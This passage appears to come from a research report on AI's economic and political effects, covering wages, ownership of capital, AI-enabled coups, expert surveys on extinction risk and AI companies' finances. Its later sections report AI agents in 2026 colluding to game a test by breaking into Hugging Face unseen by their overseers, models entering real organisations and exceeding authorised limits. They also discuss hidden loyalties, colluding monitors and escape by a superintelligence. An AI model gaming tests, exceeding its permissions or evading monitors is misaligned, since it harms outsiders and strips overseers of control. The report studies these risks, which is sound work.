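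Korinek gives eight reasons why some work may stay with people. Firms need time to adopt new machines, robots need practice, customers may distrust them, and the law requires human judges and company officers. Some people will want a human therapist or footballer, some religions require human priests, and someone has to decide what AI systems should value. Korinek expects many of these reasons to weaken. For example, a doctor may become a "human veneer" who reads out the AI's diagnosis, until a younger generation of patients no longer sees a need for her.

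### Would wages fall?

Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, compares the change to the Industrial Revolution in reverse. Before it, land was scarce, and populations grew until most people earned only enough to survive. Afterwards, labour was scarce, and wages in rich countries rose along with output, which has grown about twentyfold. He writes output in an economy with AGI and capable robots as:

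Y = A × F(K, L + M)

Here A is technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and equipment, L is human labour and M is machines that do the same work as people. L and M are added together, so one more machine has the same effect as one more worker. Since firms can keep building machines, labour is no longer scarce.

Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh modelled four ways this could happen. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that AI can handle more complex tasks each year.

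| Scenario | Work that AI can take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | More each year, but never all of it | Rise roughly in step with income from capital |
| Baseline AGI | All of it within 20 years | Rise at first, then collapse before AI can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All of it within 5 years | Start to collapse in year 3 |
| Bout of automation | A great deal at once, but never all of it | Collapse, then recover and grow |

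Automation lowers pay by pushing workers into the tasks that remain, while investment in new buildings and equipment raises pay by making workers more productive. If automation outpaces investment, wages can fall even though many tasks still need people. In the baseline scenario, the economy ends up growing by 18 percent a year while labour's share of income falls sharply. The scenarios differ mainly in whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be, which nobody knows.

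Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but equally pessimistic about labour's share of income. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not expand. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, the arts and, he suggests, academic economics may be supplementary. AI would eventually be able to do both kinds of work. Firms would automate the bottlenecks but might leave some supplementary work to people, because their computing power would be more useful elsewhere.

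Restrepo presents this only as an intriguing possibility, though Fortune (2026) reported it as an argument that most human work won't be automated. These jobs also wouldn't bring rising wages. Restaurants would replace waiters whose pay rose above the cost of the computing power and robotics needed to do the same work.

The cost that matters in Restrepo's model is what the computing power could earn elsewhere. If the power that replaces a bookkeeper for an hour could earn $30 designing drugs, a firm would pay her up to $30 to free it for that. His model therefore keeps wages above zero however capable AI becomes, but it also limits labour's share of income to:

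H / (Q + H)

If the computing power that exists equals the amount needed to replace all human work, workers can get at most half of all income. If it is 99 times that amount, they can get at most 1 percent.

This could take some time, judging by Restrepo's figures. He cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains would perform at least 8 × 10²⁵. The world's computers could perform about 10²¹, according to the 2023 estimate he uses. Their computing power would have to grow about 80,000-fold, or double more than 16 times, to match all those brains. But AI may need much less computing power than a brain to do a person's job, in which case labour's share would start to shrink far sooner.

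Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn at least their old wages. In a competitive economy, employers outside the zone must pay them at least as much, because otherwise output would rise if they moved.

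The proof covers workers as a group, so bookkeepers could still lose while nurses gained. Restrepo also accepts that it fails if people and machines compete for other scarce things, such as land. An office worker who moved to the zone would need an office, and its owner might prefer to lease the land to a data centre. He replies that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But tenants wouldn't receive the income from the land they rent. Korinek's formula includes capital that people and machines both need, which helps to explain why wages can collapse in his scenarios.

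Even workers who gain in the long run could do badly for a few years. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually and workers to move to other tasks as theirs are automated. If computing power is plentiful and only the software is missing, a breakthrough could suddenly cut a profession's pay.

### Who would own the machines

Falling wages would matter less if everyone owned a similar share of the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Stanford economist Philip Trammell and technology podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that ownership would become extremely concentrated. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to keep growing, because the rich save more and earn higher returns on their savings.

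Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and workers earned more. This kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20 and 40 percent. But robots can use tools themselves, so additional capital would no longer need additional workers to be productive.

A small share of people own most of the kind of capital that would gain from superintelligence. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares held by households, while the poorer half of Americans own 1 percent. The poorer half have about half their wealth in housing, and cheap houses aren't used to make robots. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has also grown, from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and most savers can't invest in these firms.

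Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all the income. The American figure is 0.42, and the highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise the coefficient to about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

In practice the rich would probably earn a higher rate of return on their savings, and small differences compound. If two people started with the same amount and spent nothing for a century, the one who earned 10 percent a year would end up more than six times as rich as the one who earned 8 percent. In the past, a clever founder could become richer than the heirs to an old fortune. If AI systems founded the companies, people could no longer catch up that way.

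Trammell and Patel expect the same to happen between countries. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones in recent decades because they could import equipment and had underused workers to operate it. If factories didn't need workers, their owners would have no reason to build them where labour is cheap. Oil and minerals might help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in the developing world.

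Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. He says labour's share could fall to zero if machines were perfect substitutes for people, which would make labour worthless, or if capital kept growing without limit. But perfect substitution does not seem to make labour worthless, since the two-dollar machine is a perfect substitute for the bookkeeper and her hour is still worth $2. Labour's share falls to zero only if owners go on adding machines, so the important question is whether capital would keep growing without limit.

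Albrecht doubts that a few owners or rulers would take most of the gains. The progress that makes AI better also makes last year's computers obsolete, and investors need to recover that loss. If savers want a return of 4 percent and a computer loses 30 percent of its value each year, it has to earn about 34 cents a year for every dollar invested. Once computers became plentiful enough, another one might not earn that much, and investors would stop adding more. Capital's share of income might then settle at 60 or 70 percent. He is right that a share of 100 percent is an extreme case, but 70 percent would still be a large change.

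Other critics question the essay's politics. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that many of its key assumptions are unstated and that some are absurd. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, finds it contradictory to imagine that AI does everything while property law stays the same. He also notes that people created valuable new work when machines took over farming. But those who left the farms moved to jobs that machines couldn't do, and Trammell and Patel ask what happens when no such jobs are left. Thompson's point about property is stronger, because shares keep their value only if a government is willing to enforce their owners' rights.

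### When a state no longer needs its people

Governments spend money on their citizens for many reasons, and one is that the spending can bring in more tax than it costs. Suppose a child's schooling costs $10,000 a year for 12 years, or $120,000. If she then works 2,000 hours a year at $20 an hour and pays a quarter of it in tax, the state collects $400,000 over 40 years. At $2 an hour it would collect $40,000, which is $80,000 less than it spent on her schooling.

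Drago and Laine call this change in incentives the intelligence curse. They expect it to begin inside companies, where AI would replace junior staff first and then more senior staff. They argue, as do Kulveit and colleagues, that states and companies that no longer depended on people would have little reason to invest in them. They compare such states and companies to countries that depend on income from oil or minerals.

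Carvalho (2025) says in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that industrialisation caused so much upheaval that governments feared socialist revolutions, and that advanced economies built welfare states to prevent them. The rich also needed healthy, educated workers. If AI and robots did the work, he argues, elites would have an incentive to undo those reforms and none to support a basic income.

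Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. He describes two ways it could get worse. Governments that wanted growth and feared foreign rivals might give AI companies special legal treatment, which would help the companies absorb other industries and merge with the security services. A company in that position could punish a country by cutting off its AI, much as a union punishes an employer by striking. People might also stop learning difficult skills because they expected AI to be better at them, which would make workers easier to replace even if AI hadn't improved.

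He thinks this could prevent the rapid growth that other economists predict. His account usefully lists things that could go wrong together, but it gives little idea of how likely they are.

### Oil states that didn't neglect their people

Some evidence supports the comparison with oil states. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. They followed countries over long periods and found that becoming dependent on oil or minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian.

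Norway is the exception people usually cite. It was already a stable democracy when companies found its large North Sea oil fields in 1969, and voters could insist that the money belonged to them. The state saves much of the revenue in a public fund now worth roughly $2 trillion. Its example suggests that a country can keep good institutions through a windfall if it has them beforehand, which is encouraging for today's democracies.

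But Norway still depends on its citizens' work. Most have jobs outside the oil industry, and the state taxes their wages heavily. Norway's example therefore doesn't show whether a democracy would survive if its citizens' work were worth almost nothing.

Kuwait and Qatar come closer to that case. Their governments could fund themselves from oil and gas with little help from most citizens, yet they pay for generous public jobs, healthcare and schooling. They give citizens much less political power than Norway does, and migrant workers, who make up most of the population, get far less than citizens do. So a government may share its wealth with people it doesn't need, because it wants their loyalty or feels some obligation to them, but it can also decide who counts as a citizen.

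### Seizing a state

A small group might also seize power before its government loses interest in the public. Coups have always required the help of many people. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for such help. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later bought. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents and spread propaganda.

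The first route would take years, because a government would have to replace a large part of its army, and others could object in that time. The hidden route would give less warning, but the plotters would have to control the system's goals very precisely, so it is most dangerous if alignment turns out to be easy. The last route depends on a large gap between the best AI and the next best. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want many parties to have access to the most advanced AI, and democratic countries to spread data centres and chip-making among themselves.

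AI might also make a dictatorship easier to run. Central planners have usually failed because they couldn't gather and use all the knowledge that people in a market have. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose chapter Agrawal and colleagues summarise, argue that AI could process enough information to make central decisions more efficient than markets. A ruler would then lose less by putting the whole economy under his control.

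### Why most people might still gain

The opposing case requires only that most people gain in absolute terms, and there are good reasons to expect this if markets and elections keep working.

Inventors have seldom kept most of the value of their inventions. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations over the previous half-century, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. AI companies may keep a similarly small share if they sell similar systems and undercut one another. Chatterji, Rock and Talamás, in a chapter described by Agrawal and colleagues, expect large corporations to lose some of their advantages when any start-up can use expert-level AI.

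That record is less reassuring about owners in general than about AI companies, because the consumers who benefited from lower prices in the period Nordhaus studied also had wages to spend. Someone with no wages, shares or public support can't buy even very cheap goods.

Such support would be affordable. If an economy grew by 18 percent a year, as in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, it would be more than five times as large after ten years. If workers earned 60 percent of national income at the start, less than 12 percent of the larger economy's output would equal their original earnings. Korinek says that giving displaced workers a small share of the growing output could leave nobody worse off, although he expects political obstacles.

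Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments limit taxes today partly because people might work less if they kept less of their pay, but that would no longer matter much. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

Whether democracy would last is harder to say. One common theory is that ordinary people won the vote because factories needed their labor and they could strike. Trammell and Patel reply that people can also have power because they can do damage, and that a society could deliberately preserve some of people's power after work stops providing it. They compare this to going to the gym once jobs no longer keep people fit.

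In a comment on the essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the weapons it mentions, such as engineered viruses, would hurt people much more than they would hurt a state run by machines. Such a state might also decide that a large free population was too dangerous. This is a convincing reply to the idea that a threat of violence could protect democracy for long. Courts, elections and a divided government look like better protection, and they would be easier to strengthen while the state still depends on human officials and soldiers.

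### Who would have a reason to race

If most of the gains went to owners, an American bookkeeper without shares would have to compete with the two-dollar machine whether an American or a Chinese company built it. If she was safe from foreign attack either way, she would gain from an American victory mainly if Washington taxed the winner and spent the money on people like her. Until she knew how much it would tax and spend, she would have little reason to support a race that raised the risk of losing control of the AI.

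The company's owners have a much stronger reason to hurry if they expect a lasting lead. If rivals could soon sell the same service, prices would fall and much of the profit would disappear. A ruler who wanted to be free of elections and disobedient soldiers might race even if his country would be better off waiting. Workers have an interest in delay, because they can bargain best while employers and armies still need them. It would help them to settle how the gains will be shared before AI can replace them.

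Governments that wanted to share the gains might also have to compete for investment. Trammell and Patel point out that owners can escape a tax by building their next factories elsewhere. When capital earns 5 percent a year, an investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries and reinvests only in the one with lower taxes will have twice as much there as in the other after about a decade. If capital earned 100 percent, this would take a year at most. A country that taxed its AI owners heavily could quickly fall behind one that didn't, so each government would have a reason to keep taxes low unless its rivals agreed to raise theirs too.

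## How likely builders are to keep control

A tax on the owners of AI is useful only if the owners control their machines. The longer lives Bostrom hopes for and the military lead Aschenbrenner wants also depend on someone staying in control, and experts disagree enormously about how likely that is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks it is effectively zero.

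### What Grace asked AI researchers

Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led four rounds of a large survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart repeat this range in the peer-reviewed version.

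Nearly all respondents answered a general question by dividing 100 percentage points among long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, on the assumption that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Most also answered one of three questions about extinction.

| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines can do every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
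| AI advances causing extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI advances causing either of these within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing either of these | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The question about control got the highest answers, even though extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means. The gap could arise because different people answered the two questions, but more likely, naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Grace and her co-authors mention a related study in which college graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked about the risk. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave far lower numbers.

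These figures don't measure the chance that the builders of a superintelligence would lose control of it. Builders could lose control without anyone dying, and AI could cause a catastrophe while doing exactly what a terrorist told it. Most of the questions also leave open whether anyone builds a superintelligence. Suppose someone sees a 10 percent chance of disaster within 100 years, thinks only a superintelligence could cause it, and sees an even chance that one will exist by then. That person's estimates imply a 20 percent chance of disaster if a superintelligence is built in that time.

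Only 15 percent of the researchers Grace contacted for *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Paul Christiano, discussing the survey, considered what would follow if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply. About 20 percent of researchers, instead of 40 percent, would then give at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something similar, which would still be a lot of people.

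About 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad one. Grace also asked about eleven traits that some AI systems might have in 2043. In response, 82 percent thought it likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and seeking power was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. More than half thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI.

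### Newer estimates

Grace ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power had doubled to 10 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can double a median. Across the three extinction questions, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

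The response rate was lower this time, at about 10 percent. Grace and her colleagues think the sample probably had too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find respondents. The answers also predate everything that AI agents did in 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute got much lower numbers in spring 2026. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked AI experts and superforecasters, who have good records at predicting world events, how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put this at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 percent, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

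Killing a tenth of humanity is easier than killing everyone, so these numbers should be higher than Grace's. But she also counted outcomes in which humans permanently lost power and few people died, and the Institute didn't. Its experts may also expect weaker AI, since their median forecast is for much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories predict. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, including superforecasters, whose good records are on questions settled within a few years.

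Other recent figures sound worse because the survey questions were easier to say yes to. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030. But the survey counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cost that much. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 30 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. "Very plausible" could mean 5 percent to one person and 60 percent to another.

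Some people who have worked at AI companies are more worried than the average researcher. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, with no date (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Christiano, long more hopeful than Yudkowsky, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

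These people know the systems well, but they aren't a random sample. Irving spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found its twelve speakers through its own contacts. It admits that safety staff are over-represented. Another speaker, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, tells viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, calls 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but says nobody knows how to estimate it.

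In Grace's survey, people who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* adds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Studying the arguments may persuade people, but people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to study it, and surveys like these can't separate the two explanations.

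Most of the averages for AI researchers in Grace's surveys lie between 5 and 20 percent, and Roussel and colleagues use 15 percent in their model of the race. That figure is a reasonable starting point, though it is not a measurement.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Tegmark treats the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 as an early warning. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to find out how the test would score them and to game it.

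Nothing in this suggests that the agents sought power. They found an unexpected way to pursue a goal, which most of Grace's respondents had predicted AI systems would do in 2043. It is more worrying that hundreds of agents worked together, because a developer might hope to use some AI systems to monitor others, and that would fail if the monitors joined in.

The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Insider.gr. OpenAI says the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and that it didn't realize until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then.

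On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three real organisations during tests going back to April. The people who set up the tests were partly at fault because they had misconfigured them. In September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. The case shows that a leading developer still can't reliably make a new model respect its limits, but also that testing can reveal the failure before release.

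Both companies paused some of their work after these incidents. People could still switch off every system involved, so none of the incidents was a loss of control. But in two of the three cases the developer had lost track of what its systems were doing, and this harmed outsiders.

### What developers have managed to fix

There is also evidence that alignment failures can be fixed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers, AI systems that do research, had mitigated all ten targeted failures. If AI can do this work, developers could put far more effort into safety than human researchers could alone, and that effort could grow as the systems improve.

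Ten successes out of ten are limited evidence that a method is reliable. A method that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Mitigating a failure can also mean only making it rarer, which may be good enough for a chatbot that flatters its users, but not for a system that needs only one chance to escape. These ten failures were also already known, and the failure that matters most may be one that nobody has thought to look for.

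Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, rates the risk from misalignment as low. The company knows the model better than anyone else, but it also wants to sell the model. A low rating is easier to believe when outsiders can check it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators.

Even a correct rating for this model would be weak evidence about the risk from a superintelligence. A model can be low-risk because its goals are good, or because it isn't capable enough to do much damage with bad ones. Safety that comes from limited capability will disappear as models improve.

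### From today's systems to a superintelligence

Pessimists expected AI systems to break rules in pursuit of their goals, and optimists expected early failures that engineers would find and repair. Both can say that 2026 went roughly as they had predicted, so the year should change few minds. Suppose someone starts with a 20 percent estimate that control will eventually fail, and thinks the July attack was 1.5 times as likely if control will fail as if it will hold. They should raise their estimate to about 27 percent. If they also think the ten repairs were 1.5 times as likely if control will hold as if it will fail, they should lower it back to 20 percent.

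We know only about the failures that somebody found. OpenAI took a week to trace the July attack to its own agents, and it could take that long because they weren't capable of using the time to escape its control. A superintelligence might be able to escape in that time, and it might also leave no evidence to trace.

The successes have a similar limitation. Researchers can tell whether a repair has worked on today's models because they can usually judge the models' behaviour for themselves. If a superintelligence produced a million lines of code or a plan for a national power grid, people might not be able to tell good work from sabotage.

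Many researchers hope to keep control in stages, with each generation of AI helping people to align and supervise the next. If there were ten steps and each had a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten would succeed would be about 60 percent. That estimate is too low if people can correct a mistake at one step during the next, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they can.

Every builder also has to keep control. If five companies each had a 95 percent chance of keeping it, and their chances were independent, the chance that all five did would be about 77 percent.

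Staged methods would be more likely to work if progress were slow enough for people to learn from each step. The median respondent in Grace's 2023 survey gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of being able to do every task, but a 60 percent chance within thirty. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that the mathematician I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, said its benefits depended on the machine staying controllable. It also describes current systems that can propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at further changes, but adds that this doesn't prove a self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

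### What should change the estimate

The events of 2026 don't justify putting the chance that builders lose control at zero or at 99 percent. That estimate should rise if a developer discovers that a model has hidden its aims for months, especially if an earlier repair seemed to have removed them. It should also rise if repairs that work on one generation of models fail on the next, or if AI systems do so much of the safety research that people can no longer check it. Another escape by agents chasing a test score should matter less, since people already know this can happen, unless the developer again learns of it late.

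Blind tests could lower the estimated chance that builders lose control. One team could train a model to have a secret goal, and another could try to find it without knowing what it was. If the second team repeatedly found such goals in models more capable than those it had practised on, that would be much better evidence of control than a list of known faults that had been repaired. A repair that also prevented failures it wasn't designed to prevent would be much better evidence too.

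Being able to learn why a system made a particular choice would help a great deal. In Grace's 2023 survey, only 20 percent of respondents thought it more likely than not that users would be able to do this by 2028. Another year of good behaviour in ordinary tests would be less reassuring, because systems may recognise when they are being tested.

The estimate also depends on how fast the builders go. Insider.gr reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's optimists and pessimists agreed that slower progress would make a catastrophe much less likely, and that both experts and superforecasters roughly doubled their estimates when they assumed rapid progress. Doubling would raise the median expert's estimate of 5 percent by 2100 to about 10 percent. A government deciding whether to race should use the estimate for rapid progress, because a race is meant to produce rapid progress.

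## Who is capturing the gains so far

People can still switch off every AI system on the market, so current figures show who gains while people control AI. The usual benchmark is Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create. If AI follows that pattern, nearly all the gains should go to users, and AI companies are competing for a small share.

### How Nordhaus reached 2 percent

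In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus used productivity growth between 1948 and 2001 to measure how much innovation saved the economy, then estimated how much of the saving became profit beyond a normal return on capital. Innovators kept about 7 percent of the saving at first, and he judged that this profit shrank by about 20 percent a year as rivals copied the idea or found a better one.

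Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year forever. The inventor keeps $7 in the first year and a fifth less each year after that, for a total of $35. At a discount rate of 9 percent, those profits are worth about $26 today and the savings about $1,210, so the inventor's share is 2.2 percent, which matches Nordhaus's figure.

This average covers the whole economy, including many ideas that nobody could patent or keep secret. A company whose rivals can't catch up keeps far more. If the inventor's profit in the example never shrank, the share would stay at 7 percent.

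### The chip seller's profits

The largest profits from AI have so far gone to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI systems run on. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Out of every $100 in sales, it spent $25 on making the products and less than $9 on research and administration, and kept $66 as operating profit. Nvidia reported that revenue rose to $115.8 billion and operating profit to $77.5 billion in the following quarter. These quarterly figures are unaudited.

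Most of this profit looks like rent. In July, shareholders' equity in Nvidia was $229 billion, including retained profits. A 10 percent annual return on that would be about $11 billion for half a year, but Nvidia's operating profit for the half-year was $117 billion. Part of the difference is a reward for betting on AI chips before many people wanted them. Still, Nvidia would almost certainly keep making chips if it earned half as much.

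Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion through dividends and share buybacks in the October quarter. Because the rich own most shares, Nvidia's results support the view that a few owners take most of the gains.

A margin shows how much of the price is profit, though, and the price may be a small part of the chip's value. If a chip costs $10,000 to make, sells for $40,000 and does $1 million worth of work in its lifetime, Nvidia's $30,000 profit is 3 percent of that value. Nobody has a good estimate of what a chip's lifetime work is worth.

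Nvidia's profits also don't seem to be fading as Nordhaus's average would suggest. By its own adjusted measure, Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) was 75.5 percent in fiscal 2025, fell to 71.3 percent in fiscal 2026 and has since returned to about 75 percent. RTTNews' *NVIDIA Q3 Profit More Than Doubles* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects a margin of 71 to 72 percent next quarter, on sales of about $130 billion. Its suppliers or customers would then keep roughly $4 billion more than they would at October's margin.

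Memory makers may get some of that money. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of long contracts for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia's biggest customers could take some of it too. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the October quarter, and several of them, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips, which they have more reason to use if Nvidia raises its prices.

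### Developers have revenue but little profit

Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so outsiders can compare a leading developer's results with Nvidia's. The Anthropic figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and the full-year Nvidia figures come from Nvidia.

| | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
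| Nvidia, year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $130.4 billion profit |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion loss |
| Nvidia, six months to July 2026 | $177.8 billion | $117.3 billion profit |
| Anthropic, six months to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion loss |

American rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts but allow unaudited half-year figures, so the 2026 results deserve a little more caution.

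Anthropic's operating loss fell from $1.76 per dollar of revenue in 2025 to about 4 cents in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that its revenue for the nine months to September was $33.2 billion, so it took in more between July and September than in the first half of the year. If costs grow more slowly than revenue, Anthropic will soon make an operating profit.

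The net loss reported in headlines was much larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Most of it came from bonds that investors could exchange for shares, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (Khaleej Times, 2026). As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it might have to give the bondholders. They gained at the expense of the other owners, and accountants record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

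Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls Anthropic profitable because it had $3.9 billion in positive cash flow in the first half. The operating result is a better guide because it excludes the bonds but includes costs that Anthropic hasn't yet paid in cash. By that measure, Anthropic was close to breaking even.

Anthropic's owners have already become very rich. Dario Amodei and six co-founders own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to the Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the share sale raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares were trading at around $99 later on the first day of trading, so investors who bought at the offer price had gained about $16 billion on paper.

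Suppliers and developers also benefit from each other's success. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the investors in a $26 billion sale of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing power, about 13 years of revenue at its July-to-September rate, so it has promised much of its future revenue to suppliers.

OpenAI's finances are harder to judge because the company is still private. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that its annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. That figure is a projection from current sales, and no audited accounts have been published to support it. Bloomberg reported that month that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The best public evidence on its losses is older. Microsoft, which owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, said these losses cut its own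 net income by $3.1 billion in the three months to September 2025, which suggests that OpenAI lost around $12 billion in that period.

Investors clearly expect developers to keep a larger share of the value they create than Nordhaus's innovators did. If Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation equalled 2.2 percent of the value it will create, the total would be about $91 trillion. At a 9 percent discount rate, that is equivalent to benefits of roughly $8 trillion a year forever, or about 7 percent of the world's present output, from one company's products. Investors more likely expect Anthropic to keep more than 2.2 percent.

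Investors may be wrong. In October, some cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times. Korinek suggests watching share prices for signs that investors expect AGI, but warns that markets are prone to booms and busts. For now, the developers' owners are gaining mostly from expected profits, unlike Nvidia's owners, who are gaining from profits the company actually makes.

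### Cheaper answers, longer answers

Users gain when the same capability costs less, and they have already gained a lot this way. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tracked the price of using a model that could reach a given test score in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test, with a median of 50.

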